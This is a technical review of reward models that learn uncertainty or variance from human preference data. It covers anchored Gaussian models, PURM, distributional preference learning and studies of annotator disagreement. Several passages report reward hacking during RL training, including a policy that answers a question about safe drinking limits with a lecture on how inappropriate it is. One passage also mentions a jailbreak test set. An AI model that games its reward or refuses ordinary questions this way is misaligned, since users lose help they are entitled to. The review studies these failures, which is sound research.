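The real datasets have no anchor labels, so Fang and colleagues made the labels from AI scores. One source of scores is Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 3 billion parameters. The other two are language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which grade each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities, such as factual correctness and completeness. A weighted average of the six grades gives one score. The thresholds are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores in the training data, so a quarter of responses fail both and a quarter pass both.

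The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for models with 3 billion parameters, along with the accuracy of each judge on its own.

| | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 79.4% | |
| Bradley-Terry, majority choice | 75.9% | 77.7% | |
| Gaussian | 73.2% | 78.7% | |
| Anchored with Skywork | 82.1% | 82.7% | 93.1% |
| Anchored with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |
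| Anchored with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 83.8% | 81.7% |

The anchored models did better in every row, and on the smallest backbone, they beat nearly all of the baselines with half of the anchor labels. The gains were less consistent elsewhere. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preference votes, the best anchored model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 63.0%, against 60.9% for Bradley-Terry. After training on MultiPref, the model anchored with DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%. With the 8-billion-parameter backbone and HelpSteer2, the anchored models scored between 87.6% and 88.8% on RewardBench, about the same as the plain Gaussian model's 88.2%.

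These comparisons do not show that a better variance caused the improvement. The anchor labels carry information about quality from judges that are mostly much more accurate than the baselines, and the baselines are trained without this information. A model that learns which responses Skywork places in the top quarter should rank responses better even without a variance output.

Copying the judge isn't the whole explanation, though. The model anchored with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on HelpSteer3 outperformed its own judge, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced less accurate models than DeepSeek-V4-Flash despite being the more accurate judge. The votes and the anchors evidently complement each other. The experiments lack a constant-σ control, which would train a model on the same votes and anchor labels but fix σ at 1 for every response.

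### A single judge does not disagree with itself

A larger problem is that, in the experiments on real data, the labels that anchor σ don't reflect how much people disagree about a response. In the theory and the simulation, the labels for a response come from a random draw of its reward, as if a randomly chosen person had judged it. When people disagree about the response, its labels vary, and that variation determines σ. In the real-data experiments, the labels instead come from one judge's score, and Fang and colleagues set the DeepSeek models to temperature zero, which removes nearly all randomness.

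The chance of passing a threshold then describes how confidently the network can predict the judge's score from the text. Suppose the network gives a response a 95% chance of passing the low threshold and a 95% chance of failing the high one. Then z₁ = 1.64 and z₂ = −1.64, and σ is 0.30 times the distance between the thresholds. If both chances are only 70%, σ is 0.95 times that distance. σ triples because the judge's score is harder to predict, and people's opinions play no part in the change.

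The two parts of the loss can therefore conflict. If DeepSeek reliably gives blunt advice a middling score, the anchor labels push σ towards zero for the kind of response that splits the votes. The votes may push σ up, and they have ten times the weight in the loss. But if the network can fit a split vote by shrinking the margin, it can fit both the votes and the anchors with a small σ.

The weaker correlation between μ and σ, which Fang and colleagues take as evidence that the anchors separate quality from uncertainty, has other possible explanations. If free scales caused the correlation, shared thresholds would weaken it whatever the labels measured. A σ that tracked the judge's unpredictability, or nothing at all, could also have a low correlation with μ. It would be more useful to compare σ with the annotators' actual votes.

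The labels would match the theory if they came from people, with each response going to one randomly chosen annotator who judged it bad, acceptable or good. These judgments are ratings on a three-point scale. Estimating the variance, which preference votes cannot determine, would therefore mean collecting ratings, though coarse ones are enough.

### Selecting and training with the anchored model

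Fang and colleagues also used their reward models to select responses from a policy, a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and to train it. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, supplied the gold reward. For best-of-N, the policy generated 64 responses to each of 500 prompts. The anchored models selected responses with a higher gold reward than the baselines did, and the quantile penalty raised the gold reward further.

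Best-of-N suits this test because the free scale of each prompt doesn't affect which response it selects. Replacing μ with c(x)μ + b(x) and σ with c(x)σ turns μ − λσ into c(x)(μ − λσ) + b(x), which ranks the responses to that prompt in the same order. The same change can alter the ranking under the pessimistic reward μ − σ²/(2β). Suppose β = 1, and one response has μ = 3 and σ² = 2 while another has μ = 2.5 and σ² = 0.5. Their pessimistic rewards are 2 and 2.25, so the second ranks higher. Halving every μ and σ changes no preference probability, but the pessimistic rewards become 1.25 and 1.19, so the first ranks higher.

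However, the gold model may favour the anchored models. UltraRM was trained on UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4, so its scores probably resemble those of other AI judges more than a split human vote. The quantile result is also consistent with σ measuring how predictable the judge's scores are. Avoiding responses whose AI score is hard to predict could easily raise a gold reward that is itself an AI score. Such a σ would help catch errors in the reward, but it would not measure disagreement.

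In reinforcement learning with PPO, the anchored models gave steady gains. The gold reward soon fell for policies trained against the plain Gaussian model or the Bradley-Terry model with majority labels, although in best-of-N both had performed much like the Bradley-Terry model with vote shares. Fang and colleagues attribute the fall to reward hacking, but a difference in reward scale would also produce this pattern. Majority labels lead to larger margins, and the votes don't determine the scale of the Gaussian model's rewards. If a model's rewards are three times as large, a KL coefficient of 0.02 has the same effect as one of about 0.007, so the policy moves further from its starting point, while best-of-N is unaffected. Retuning the KL coefficient for each reward model would show how much of the difference remains.

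### Recording how strong a preference is

Some datasets record whether the chosen response was slightly better or much better, and these grades, like anchors, can fix a scale. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* analyses the case where each grade corresponds to a known margin, in fixed units of reward. Two or more comparisons for the same prompt can then determine the prompt's scale, provided that some combination of them cancels the unknown rewards and leaves a known margin. One comparison is never enough, so the result doesn't justify a separate scale for each prompt in a dataset with one pair per prompt. Each grade must also correspond to the same margin on every prompt. If annotators call a small difference "much better" on medical questions and a large one "much better" on poems, the scales will be wrong.

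Strength labels help less with the shift. *ResponseRank* (2025), which learns from the relative strength of preferences, points out that rewards remain comparable only between responses connected by similar training comparisons. Ratings do fix the shift because, as *Poolwise* notes, a loss that compares each reward with a rating penalises any constant added to a prompt's rewards.

### A distribution over nine scores

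*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the normal distribution with a probability for each whole-number score from 1 to 9. The model needs no new output layer, because these are the probabilities it assigns to the nine digits when prompted for a score. The reward is the mean of this distribution, and the chance that one response beats another is the chance that a score drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other's.

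This distribution can have two peaks, so it can represent a response that half of people would score 2 and half would score 8. The comparisons still do not determine the spread. Against a response that always scores 5, the divisive response wins half the time, but so would one that scores 4 or 6 with equal probability, whose variance is 1 rather than 9.

Chen, Wang and colleagues add quality labels, as Fang and colleagues do. Bad responses belong in the band from 1 to 3, normal ones in 4 to 6 and good ones in 7 to 9. GPT-4o produced most of the labels for general data, with manual corrections for mathematics and code. Human experts labelled the role-play data, and at least two had to agree on each label. On RewardBench, adding the labels raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy in a calibration test from 81.0% to 90.9% and cut its calibration error for the three quality levels from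 10.6% to 5.2%.

The labels also limit the variance. If a model puts all of a response's probability inside one band, σ can be at most 1, however much people disagree about the response. The comparison loss always favours moving the chosen response towards 9 and the rejected one towards 1, and there is little room for spread near either end of the scale. Together, these effects could make σ small at both ends and larger in the middle, in which case σ would again restate μ.

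Chen, Wang and colleagues present the variance as a measure of confidence that also captures disagreement between annotators. But their main experiments concern accuracy, calibration and the separation of good responses from bad ones, and they leave a penalty on the variance to future work. They also propose, for future work, allowing an ambiguous response to have more than one quality label, which is more promising for capturing disagreement. If some annotators called a response good and others called it normal, the model could spread its probability over both bands. Training would then directly encourage a wide distribution where people disagree.

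### A scale for each annotator

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, attach the scale to the annotator instead of the response. Their model is

P(response 1 wins) = sigmoid(s × (μ₁ − μ₂)),

where s depends on information about the annotator, such as age or education, and stands for how reliably that person picks the better response. At a margin of 1, an annotator with s = 2 picks it 88% of the time and one with s = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. At s = 0 the choice is random, and a negative s describes someone who tends to pick the worse response.

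This model has a free scale too, because doubling every s and halving every reward would leave the votes unchanged. Liu and colleagues remove it by assuming that one part of the formula for s is known in advance. They also assume that every feature that affects the reward differs between responses to the same prompt. A feature that depended only on the prompt would cancel in every comparison, so the data could not determine its weight. These assumptions serve the same purpose as Fang and colleagues' anchors, but they require no extra labels and are harder to check.

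Liu and colleagues report uncertainty as a confidence interval for the reward. The interval narrows as data accumulate, so this uncertainty is epistemic. In simulations, intervals designed to contain the true parameter 95% of the time did so in 94.8% to 95.8% of cases. With 200 comparisons, however, their average length was 2.5, which is wide for parameters between 0.25 and 0.5. Liu and colleagues also select responses by the lower end of the interval and report that this can improve best-of-N.

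Even this interval can restate the reward. In the paper's model, the reward is a weighted sum of the response's features, and the interval's width also grows in proportion to them. If one response's feature values are twice another's, its reward and interval width are also twice as large. So if the features vary mostly along a line through zero, the width is roughly a constant multiple of the reward's absolute value. This follows from the paper's formulas, although the paper does not discuss it.

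The model also treats disagreement differently from a Gaussian reward model. Every annotator with a positive s is more likely than not to pick the same response, so a close vote on a pair with different rewards must come from unreliable annotators. This describes a factual question that some annotators answered carelessly reasonably well, but it poorly describes the blunt message to a relative, where careful people want different things.

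We can't tell from vote counts alone which of these accounts is right. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers annotators who give only partial attention to the difference in quality and otherwise follow a default, such as picking the longer response. If 60% of annotators choose response 1, the log-odds are 0.41. This could result from a quality margin of 0.41 with full attention, a margin of 2 with about a fifth of the attention, or no difference in quality and a default that contributes 0.41. The paper proves that any set of rewards can fit the votes if the defaults are free to vary, and that neither a larger reward model nor more votes of the same kind removes the ambiguity.

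## Variance learned from win-or-lose labels

A single win-or-lose label per pair can't show whether people disagree about that pair. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a Gaussian reward model, PURM, on such labels and used its uncertainty to penalise rewards during reinforcement learning. Their policies improved for longer than policies trained against a Bradley-Terry model. But their uncertainty measure depends on the reward means as well as the learned variances, and the experiments don't show that the variances contributed to the gain.

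### Averaging the sigmoid over possible margins

PURM is a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and two outputs, the reward mean μ and the logarithm of σ. It treats the rewards of two responses as independent draws from normal distributions. The difference between two such draws is also normal, so the margin z has mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂². PURM then averages the Bradley-Terry formula over all the margins that could occur:

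P(response 1 wins) = E[sigmoid(z)].

This average has no simple formula, so Sun and colleagues estimate it from random draws of z. When the variance is zero, the average reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

The variance affects the probability because the sigmoid is curved. A margin of exactly 2 gives response 1 a 0.88 chance of winning. If the margin is instead 1 or 3 with equal probability, its mean is still 2, but the chances are 0.73 and 0.95, which average 0.84. Lowering the margin from 2 to 1 reduces the chance more than raising it from 2 to 3 increases it, because the sigmoid flattens as the margin rises above zero. At a mean margin of −2, the same spread raises the chance from 0.12 to 0.16.

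Training raises the probability of the recorded winner. It therefore shrinks the variance when the model ranks the winner higher and increases it when the model ranks the winner lower. (The appendix by Sun and colleagues calls the upper half of the sigmoid convex when it is concave, but its conclusion is right.) They consider this behaviour sensible because the model becomes less certain where it makes mistakes.

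Over many similar pairs, these pushes combine to correct overconfidence or underconfidence. Suppose annotators pick response 1 in 70% of such pairs, but the model predicts 90%. The 30% of labels that favor response 2 then outweigh the rest, and the variance grows. If the model predicts 60%, the variance shrinks. If it predicts 70%, the average push on the variance is zero, whatever the variance is. If the two means are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 at any variance, so the label has no effect on σ.

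### A smaller margin fits just as well

Changing the margin can also correct overconfidence. A margin of 2 with a variance of 1 gives response 1 a 0.845 chance of winning. A margin of 1.7 with no variance gives almost the same chance, and so does a margin of 2.7 with a variance of 4. We can't distinguish these combinations even with a thousand labels on the same pair, because the labels show only how often response 1 wins.

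A standard approximation makes the trade-off explicit:

P(response 1 wins) ≈ sigmoid((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(1 + π(σ₁² + σ₂²)/8)).

The variance reduces the effect of the margin. Unlike the pairwise Gaussian likelihood, this formula has a fixed scale, because of the 1 under the square root. Doubling the means and σ in the example changes the probability from 0.845 to 0.93. But a single pair still isn't enough to separate the variance from the margin. Comparisons with other responses could separate them in principle. By a simple count, that takes at least five responses to a prompt, all compared with each other, which gives ten probabilities for nine unknowns. With fewer responses, the model has to rely on patterns across prompts.

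A later model, *PRISM* (2026), represents conflicting preferences with several Gaussians and uses their variances as a reliability gate during policy training. It also learns from pairwise comparisons, so the same trade-off applies to its variances unless its two-stage training adds information that the comparisons lack.

### The published code has a different loss

The loss code printed in the April 2025 version of the PURM paper doesn't match the paper's derivation. The likelihood requires averaging the sigmoid over the random margins and then taking the logarithm, but the code takes the logarithm of the sigmoid for each margin and then averages. Lou and colleagues considered and rejected this loss for URM. It penalises variance on every pair, whichever response won.

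The table shows the loss for a single pair under both versions.

| | No variance | Variance 1, as derived | Variance 1, as coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner ranked higher (margin 2) | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Winner ranked lower (margin −2) | 2.13 | 1.86 | 2.18 |

A variance of 1 lowers the derived loss on the misordered pair by 0.27 but raises the coded loss on both pairs by about 0.06. If the experiments used the printed code, the loss did not reward a large variance anywhere, and differences in PURM's σ would mostly reflect how quickly it shrank for different responses. The paper's explanation of how the variance emerges would then not apply to the trained model. The printed code may also be a simplified or mistaken copy, which is a reason to check the released implementation before interpreting its σ.

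### Overlap as a measure of uncertainty

Sun and colleagues conclude that σ alone is a poor measure of uncertainty, because its significance depends on how far apart the rewards are. In their example, a response with mean 0 and σ = 1 is hard to rank against responses with means of −1 and 1, but a response with σ = 10 is easy to rank against responses with means of −10,000 and 10,000.

They therefore measure how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient. For two normal distributions it is

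BC = √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as they separate. A response's uncertainty is its average coefficient with many other responses. This is a reasonable measure of how hard the response is to rank, but a response can be easy to rank because the reward model is badly wrong about it.

The following values are for a response compared with a single reference response whose σ is 1.

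| Distance between the means | Response has σ = 1 | Response has σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.52 |

In the σ = 1 column, only the mean varies, and the uncertainty falls from 1 to 0.14. So even if a model gave every response the same σ, this measure would still assign responses different uncertainties. With a fixed set of reference responses, those uncertainties would be an exact function of μ.

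This effect makes reward hacking harder to catch. In the earlier example of the padded tip, the reward model gave the useless response a score of 20 and the useful one a score of 8. With a σ of 1 for both, the two score distributions barely overlap. The score of 20 therefore counts as certain and is not penalized, although it is the one that most needs checking. A large σ could counteract this, but only if the model had learned to assign one to unfamiliar, high-scoring responses.

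In the top row, where the means are equal, raising σ from 1 to 3 reduces the overlap, so a response with a more variable reward counts as less uncertain. Lowering σ from 1 to 1/3 reduces the overlap by the same amount. Among responses with typical scores, the measure therefore can't distinguish an unusually reliable reward from an unusually unreliable one.

Averaging over responses to many prompts is partly arbitrary, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of each prompt's rewards. Shifting all of one prompt's rewards up or down together may move them away from the rewards in the rest of the reference set and make all of that prompt's responses look certain.

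### A reference set that moves with the policy

During reinforcement learning, PURM compares each new response with up to 10,000 of the policy's most recent ones. The penalised reward is μ − λu, where u is the average overlap. Since u lies between 0 and 1 whatever the units of the reward, λ has to convert it into reward points. In the pessimistic reward that Hahami and colleagues derive, the coefficient comes from β instead.

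Because the window moves, u is no longer a fixed function of μ, even if σ is constant. Suppose every σ is 1 and the recent responses all have a mean of 0. A new response with a mean of 4 has an overlap of 0.14, and with λ = 10 its penalised reward is 2.6. Once the policy has improved and the recent responses all have a mean of 4, the same response has an overlap of 1 and a penalised reward of −6, even though the response and the reward model are unchanged. Real windows contain a range of scores, so the penalised reward would still fall, but by less.

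The penalty therefore falls most heavily on scores that the policy already gets often. A response that scores well above the recent ones gets a smaller penalty until the policy's usual scores rise to match it. A response that scores well below them also gets a smaller penalty, though its low mean usually outweighs this. The penalty may therefore encourage the policy to keep trying different things, which is a different benefit from avoiding responses that the reward model cannot judge.

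It also offers a simple explanation for why the uncertainty dropped sharply between steps 200 and 300 of the training run, just as the reward climbed quickly. When rewards rise quickly, new responses score higher than most of those in the window, so their overlap falls automatically. Sun and colleagues instead interpret the drop as the policy discovering an effective way to respond.

### Accuracy, flipped labels and unfamiliar domains

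Sun and colleagues first checked that adding a variance output does not harm the reward model. They trained on four public preference datasets and tested on RewardBench. The table lists accuracy, then average negative log-likelihood (lower is better).

| RewardBench category | Bradley-Terry | Five Bradley-Terry models | PURM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.0%, 0.180 | 95.5%, 0.168 | 96.1%, 0.151 |
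| Chat Hard | 48.8%, 1.040 | 50.7%, 1.028 | 50.2%, 1.020 |
| Safety | 75.3%, 0.519 | 78.5%, 0.473 | 76.8%, 0.507 |
| Reasoning | 93.8%, 0.383 | 96.4%, 0.358 | 96.2%, 0.354 |

PURM was slightly better than the single Bradley-Terry model in every category. Chat Hard is the most informative about the variance. PURM was right about half the time there, but its loss was 1.020, much worse than the 0.693 a model would get by predicting 50% for every pair. PURM was therefore confidently wrong on many pairs. If its variance had been large on those pairs, its predictions would have been closer to 50% and its loss lower.

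In the next test, Sun and colleagues added label noise by reversing different shares of the training preferences, from none to all, before training PURM. Its uncertainty rose as the share approached half and fell beyond that, when the reversed preferences became the consistent pattern. They take this as evidence that PURM detects aleatoric uncertainty.

A plain Bradley-Terry model with a constant σ would show the same rise and fall in overlap as more labels are reversed, because changes in the means alone produce the whole curve. If the better response in a pair should win 95% of the time, the margin is 2.9, and with σ fixed at 1 the overlap between the two responses is 0.34. Reversing 30% of the labels lowers the win rate to 68% and the best-fitting margin to 0.75, which raises the overlap to 0.93. At 50%, the margin is zero and the overlap is 1. When every label is reversed, the margin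 is −2.9 and the overlap is back to 0.34.

The noise was also spread evenly over the training data, so the test could not show whether PURM identifies which responses are contested. Reversing labels only for responses with a recognisable feature, then comparing σ at equal μ, would be a much harder test.

For epistemic uncertainty, Sun and colleagues measured the average overlap on five unfamiliar datasets:

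| Data | Average uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Chat (familiar) | 0.031 |
| Chinese | 0.046 |
| Mathematics, two datasets | 0.050 and 0.058 |
| Legal questions | 0.058 |
| Japanese | 0.065 |

All five are 48% to 110% higher than the value for the familiar data. This is encouraging, but the differences could also come from the means. A reward model that handles Japanese poorly may give most Japanese answers similar scores, and similar scores overlap more. When rewards are spread much more widely than σ, halving their spread roughly doubles the overlap, even if σ stays the same. Testing whether unfamiliarity itself mattered would require a familiar dataset with an equally narrow range of rewards.

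The low values also suggest that PURM's σ was very small. If the rewards on the chat data were roughly normal and all had the same σ, an average overlap of 0.031 would mean that the standard deviation of the rewards across responses was about 45 times σ. If that standard deviation was 3, σ would be about 0.07, and the variance would reduce the effective margins by less than 1%. The paper doesn't make this rough calculation, and large differences in σ between responses could also lower the overlap. But if the estimate is close, PURM behaves almost exactly like a Bradley-Terry model, and its uncertainty mostly reflects how many other responses have nearly the same score.

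### Training against the penalised reward

To test the penalty, Sun and colleagues split the preference data in half. They trained each method's reward model on one half and a validation reward model on the other. The validation model's scores stood in for true quality. They then used PPO to train the language model Qwen2.5-3B on prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, applying the penalty from step 100 onward.

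The validation model's scores began to fall at around step 1,500 for the policy trained against the Bradley-Terry model, and somewhat later for the one trained against the average of five such models. With PURM, the scores kept rising until around step 3,000 and peaked higher than with any other method. The validation model shares its data sources with the reward models, so it may also share their mistakes. For example, if annotators in all four datasets preferred long answers, neither half of the data would reveal the problem.

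The height of PURM's peak is better evidence than its timing, since a policy that learns more slowly will also peak later. The gain also does not come merely from letting the Bradley-Terry policy run too long, because the comparison takes each policy at its best.

Sun and colleagues also compare the final policies' answers to two questions. One question was how much alcohol is safe to drink each day. The Bradley-Terry policy responded with a lecture about how inappropriate the question was, while the PURM policy discussed recommended limits. The other question, about getting free clothes, had a similar result. The Bradley-Terry answers are clear examples of reward hacking, but they come from a checkpoint about 2,000 steps past that policy's peak, and an earlier checkpoint might have answered both questions normally.

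With λ = 0, which uses PURM's mean without any penalty, the policy did only slightly better than with the Bradley-Terry model. With λ = 10 it did much better, but with λ = 100 it failed to learn a stable strategy. So most of the improvement at λ = 10 came from the penalty, not from a more accurate mean.

But the penalty contains the means, the variances and the moving window, and any of these could have caused the improvement, so it is only weak evidence that the learned variance identified unreliable rewards.

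The most useful missing control would keep the overlap formula, the window and λ, but give every response the same σ. If a policy trained this way did as well as PURM's, the learned variance would be unnecessary. If it did worse, shuffling σ among responses with similar means would show whether it matters which response gets which σ. Sun and colleagues also didn't run the retuned-KL control, so the penalty may only have slowed the policy down.

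## Testing learned variance against human disagreement

If a learned variance measures how much people disagree, it should be larger for responses that divided their judges. Researchers can check this on data with several judgements per item, but the original papers on URM and PURM did not. The idea behind such a test dates from 2023, when Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed training reward models to predict a distribution of scores.

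### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. A reward model trained on all users' choices learns to give such information lower scores, although it matters a great deal to a minority.

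They prove that Bradley-Terry training on such data ranks responses by their average chance of beating another response, a voting rule known as the Borda count. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average value. Suppose response A is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. The average values are 6, 2.8 and 2. A beats each rival 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C 90% of the time, so its average win rate is 65%, and Bradley-Terry ranks it first.

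In distributional preference learning, the model outputs a distribution of scores for each response. One version predicts a mean and variance, trained with the pairwise Gaussian likelihood. The other assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores.

A small simulation shows that models can learn variance from comparisons in favourable conditions. The alternatives are numbers between 0 and 1, and all judges value those below 0.8 at the number itself. From 0.8 up, half of the judges value an alternative at twice its number and half value it at zero. The models correctly gave these contested alternatives a large variance. A contested alternative wins half the time against both good and bad rivals, and only a large variance fits that pattern, because an average alternative would beat the bad rivals and lose to the good ones. However, the simulation compares every alternative with every other,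 while most preference datasets have two responses per prompt.

For a test on text, Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The prompts gave away which criterion applied, so GPT-3.5 relabelled a random half of the data by the opposite one. They then measured

r² = (variance of μ across responses) / (variance of μ across responses + average σ²).

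For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on the mixture. The lower r² on the mixture shows that the mixed labels conflict, but not that σ is higher for the responses they conflict about. A model with the same σ for every response would also have a lower r² on the mixture, because conflicting labels shrink the differences between means.

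Their other test is more informative. They collected 187 pairs of responses in which one refused a harmful request and the other complied after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat safety training. They ranked the responses by the mean of the predicted distribution, then again by its 1% quantile.

| Trained on the mixture | Jailbroken response ranked higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
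| Bradley-Terry | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For a Gaussian, the 1% quantile is μ − 2.33σ. If σ were a linear function of μ, it could not have reduced jailbreaks by a third while barely changing accuracy on helpfulness, though a curved function could have if the jailbroken responses fell in a particular range of scores. The disagreement in this experiment came from two sets of instructions, and GPT-3.5 supplied half of the labels, so the result is weak evidence about whether σ can track differences between people.

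### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test against human judgements. They obtained and released the individual annotations behind two datasets that previously included only combined labels.

In MultiPref, four annotators compared the two responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. Each annotator either called a tie or slightly or significantly preferred one response. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues converted each annotator's two ratings into a preference, counting a difference of 1 as slight and a larger difference as significant. They used all 12,000 pairs, including the high-disagreement pairs that the public release leaves out.

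A pair counts as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless every judgement was a tie or a slight preference. Diverging pairs make up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read samples of diverging pairs and sorted them into ten causes. A pair can have more than one cause. These were the most common:

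| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response has 356 words and the other has 53, so people could easily disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and that treating it as noise is a mistake.

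This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the text and did not ask the annotators. Someone who prefers the short answer today might pick the long one next week. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much people's judgements vary within a single theme. Most people were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate group of careless annotators. Removing a few bad raters would therefore still leave some disagreement that doesn't come from stable differences in taste.

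### A small margin is more typical of a tie

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models often gave large margins to pairs that annotators disagreed on. A rating-based model trained on combined HelpSteer2 labels separated the two responses by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they diverged and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. Small margins were therefore a better sign that annotators saw the responses as equal than that they disagreed.

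Language models acting as judges had the same weakness. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs where people disagreed about which response was better, and in 73.1% of pairs where they agreed on a winner.

A useful variance would separate the two, by being small for bland responses and large for divisive ones.

### Two losses and a rating classifier

The simpler of the two mean-and-variance models uses the pairwise Gaussian likelihood from distributional preference learning. It treats the two rewards as independent, ignores ties and does not distinguish between slight and significant preferences.

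Zhang and colleagues' own version uses all of these labels. It treats the difference between the two rewards as normally distributed and divides the possible differences into fixed bands. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 means a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction means a slight preference, and anything larger means a significant preference. The area under the curve in each band gives the predicted probability of that label. Training minimises the KL divergence between these probabilities and the annotators' labels.

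The bands let the labels determine the spread. The table shows the model's predictions for two responses with equal means when the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5 or 2.

| Label | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | 68% | 20% |
| Slight preference, either way | 31% | 35% |
| Significant preference, either way | 0.3% | 45% |

With win-or-lose labels, both cases would give an even split. The bands serve the same purpose as the quality thresholds in the anchored models, if people mean the same thing by "significantly better" on every prompt. Neither the bands nor vote shares show which of the two responses is contested.

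The model also allows the two rewards to be correlated. For example, two nearly identical blunt replies might each divide people, yet most annotators would call the pair a tie. During training, the model sets the correlation to the share of annotators who chose a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant. New pairs have no such labels, so the detection score leaves the correlation out, and a pair like the two blunt replies can look contested.

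The third model is a classifier that uses HelpSteer2's ratings directly. For each response, it predicts the probability of every rating from 1 to 5. It measures disagreement by multiplying the probability of a 1 by the probability of a 5. A response rated 1 by half of people and 5 by the other half gets the maximum, 0.25. A split between 2 and 4 gets zero, so the measure misses moderate disagreement.

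### Results for detecting diverging pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained each model starting from Llama 3 8B and tested it on 500 held-out pairs per dataset. They measured accuracy against every annotator's label, so no model could come close to 100% on contested pairs. For ordinary reward models, the detection score flags pairs with small margins.

| Model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
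|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 0.638 | 0.400 | | |
| Mean and variance, pairwise likelihood | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, KL | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier | | | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The model trained with the pairwise likelihood picked the preferred response barely more often than chance. This is probably a training problem, not an unavoidable result of the loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues lost no accuracy when they used the same loss. Fang and colleagues trained a similar model on vote shares from both datasets, and it was about as accurate as Bradley-Terry, although σ remained strongly correlated with μ. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much better the KL loss is.

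On HelpSteer2, the two mean-and-variance models also score too close together to tell which is better. Their AUROCs are 0.573 and 0.582, a gap much smaller than the standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04 for an AUROC near 0.6 with 500 test pairs.

### How much of the result comes from the variance?

For the mean-and-variance models, the detection score is

|μA − μB| − λ(σA + σB),

and a low value flags the pair as diverging. Zhang and colleagues chose λ on 500 development pairs. They do not report its value, the AUROC at λ = 0, or the AUROC of σ alone, either in the paper or in its appendices.

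The result at λ = 0 would show how well the model's margin works by itself. It could differ from the Bradley-Terry result because the KL model also learned from ties and preference strengths, which may have made its margins more informative. Testing whether σ adds anything to the margin would require comparing pairs with similar margins, even if σ alone gave a good result.

There is also a way for a tuned λ to raise the AUROC when σ contains no new information. Suppose that σA + σB = 1 + 0.5 × |μA − μB|, so that the variances only restate the margin. With λ = 4, the score becomes

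|μA − μB| − 4 − 2 × |μA − μB| = −|μA − μB| − 4,

which flags the pairs with the *largest* margins. Reversing a detector turns an AUROC of 0.44 into 0.56. Zhang and colleagues did not give the ordinary reward models this option, but the reversed results follow from the table. On MultiPref, flagging large margins would score 0.562 with the Bradley-Terry model trained on every label and 0.600 with Nemotron. The first figure beats the pairwise-likelihood model, and the second nearly matches the KL model's 0.615.

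A large margin could work as a flag for divergence because the researchers' definition excludes pairs on which nobody has a strong preference. The pairs that count as diverging therefore tend to have noticeably different responses.

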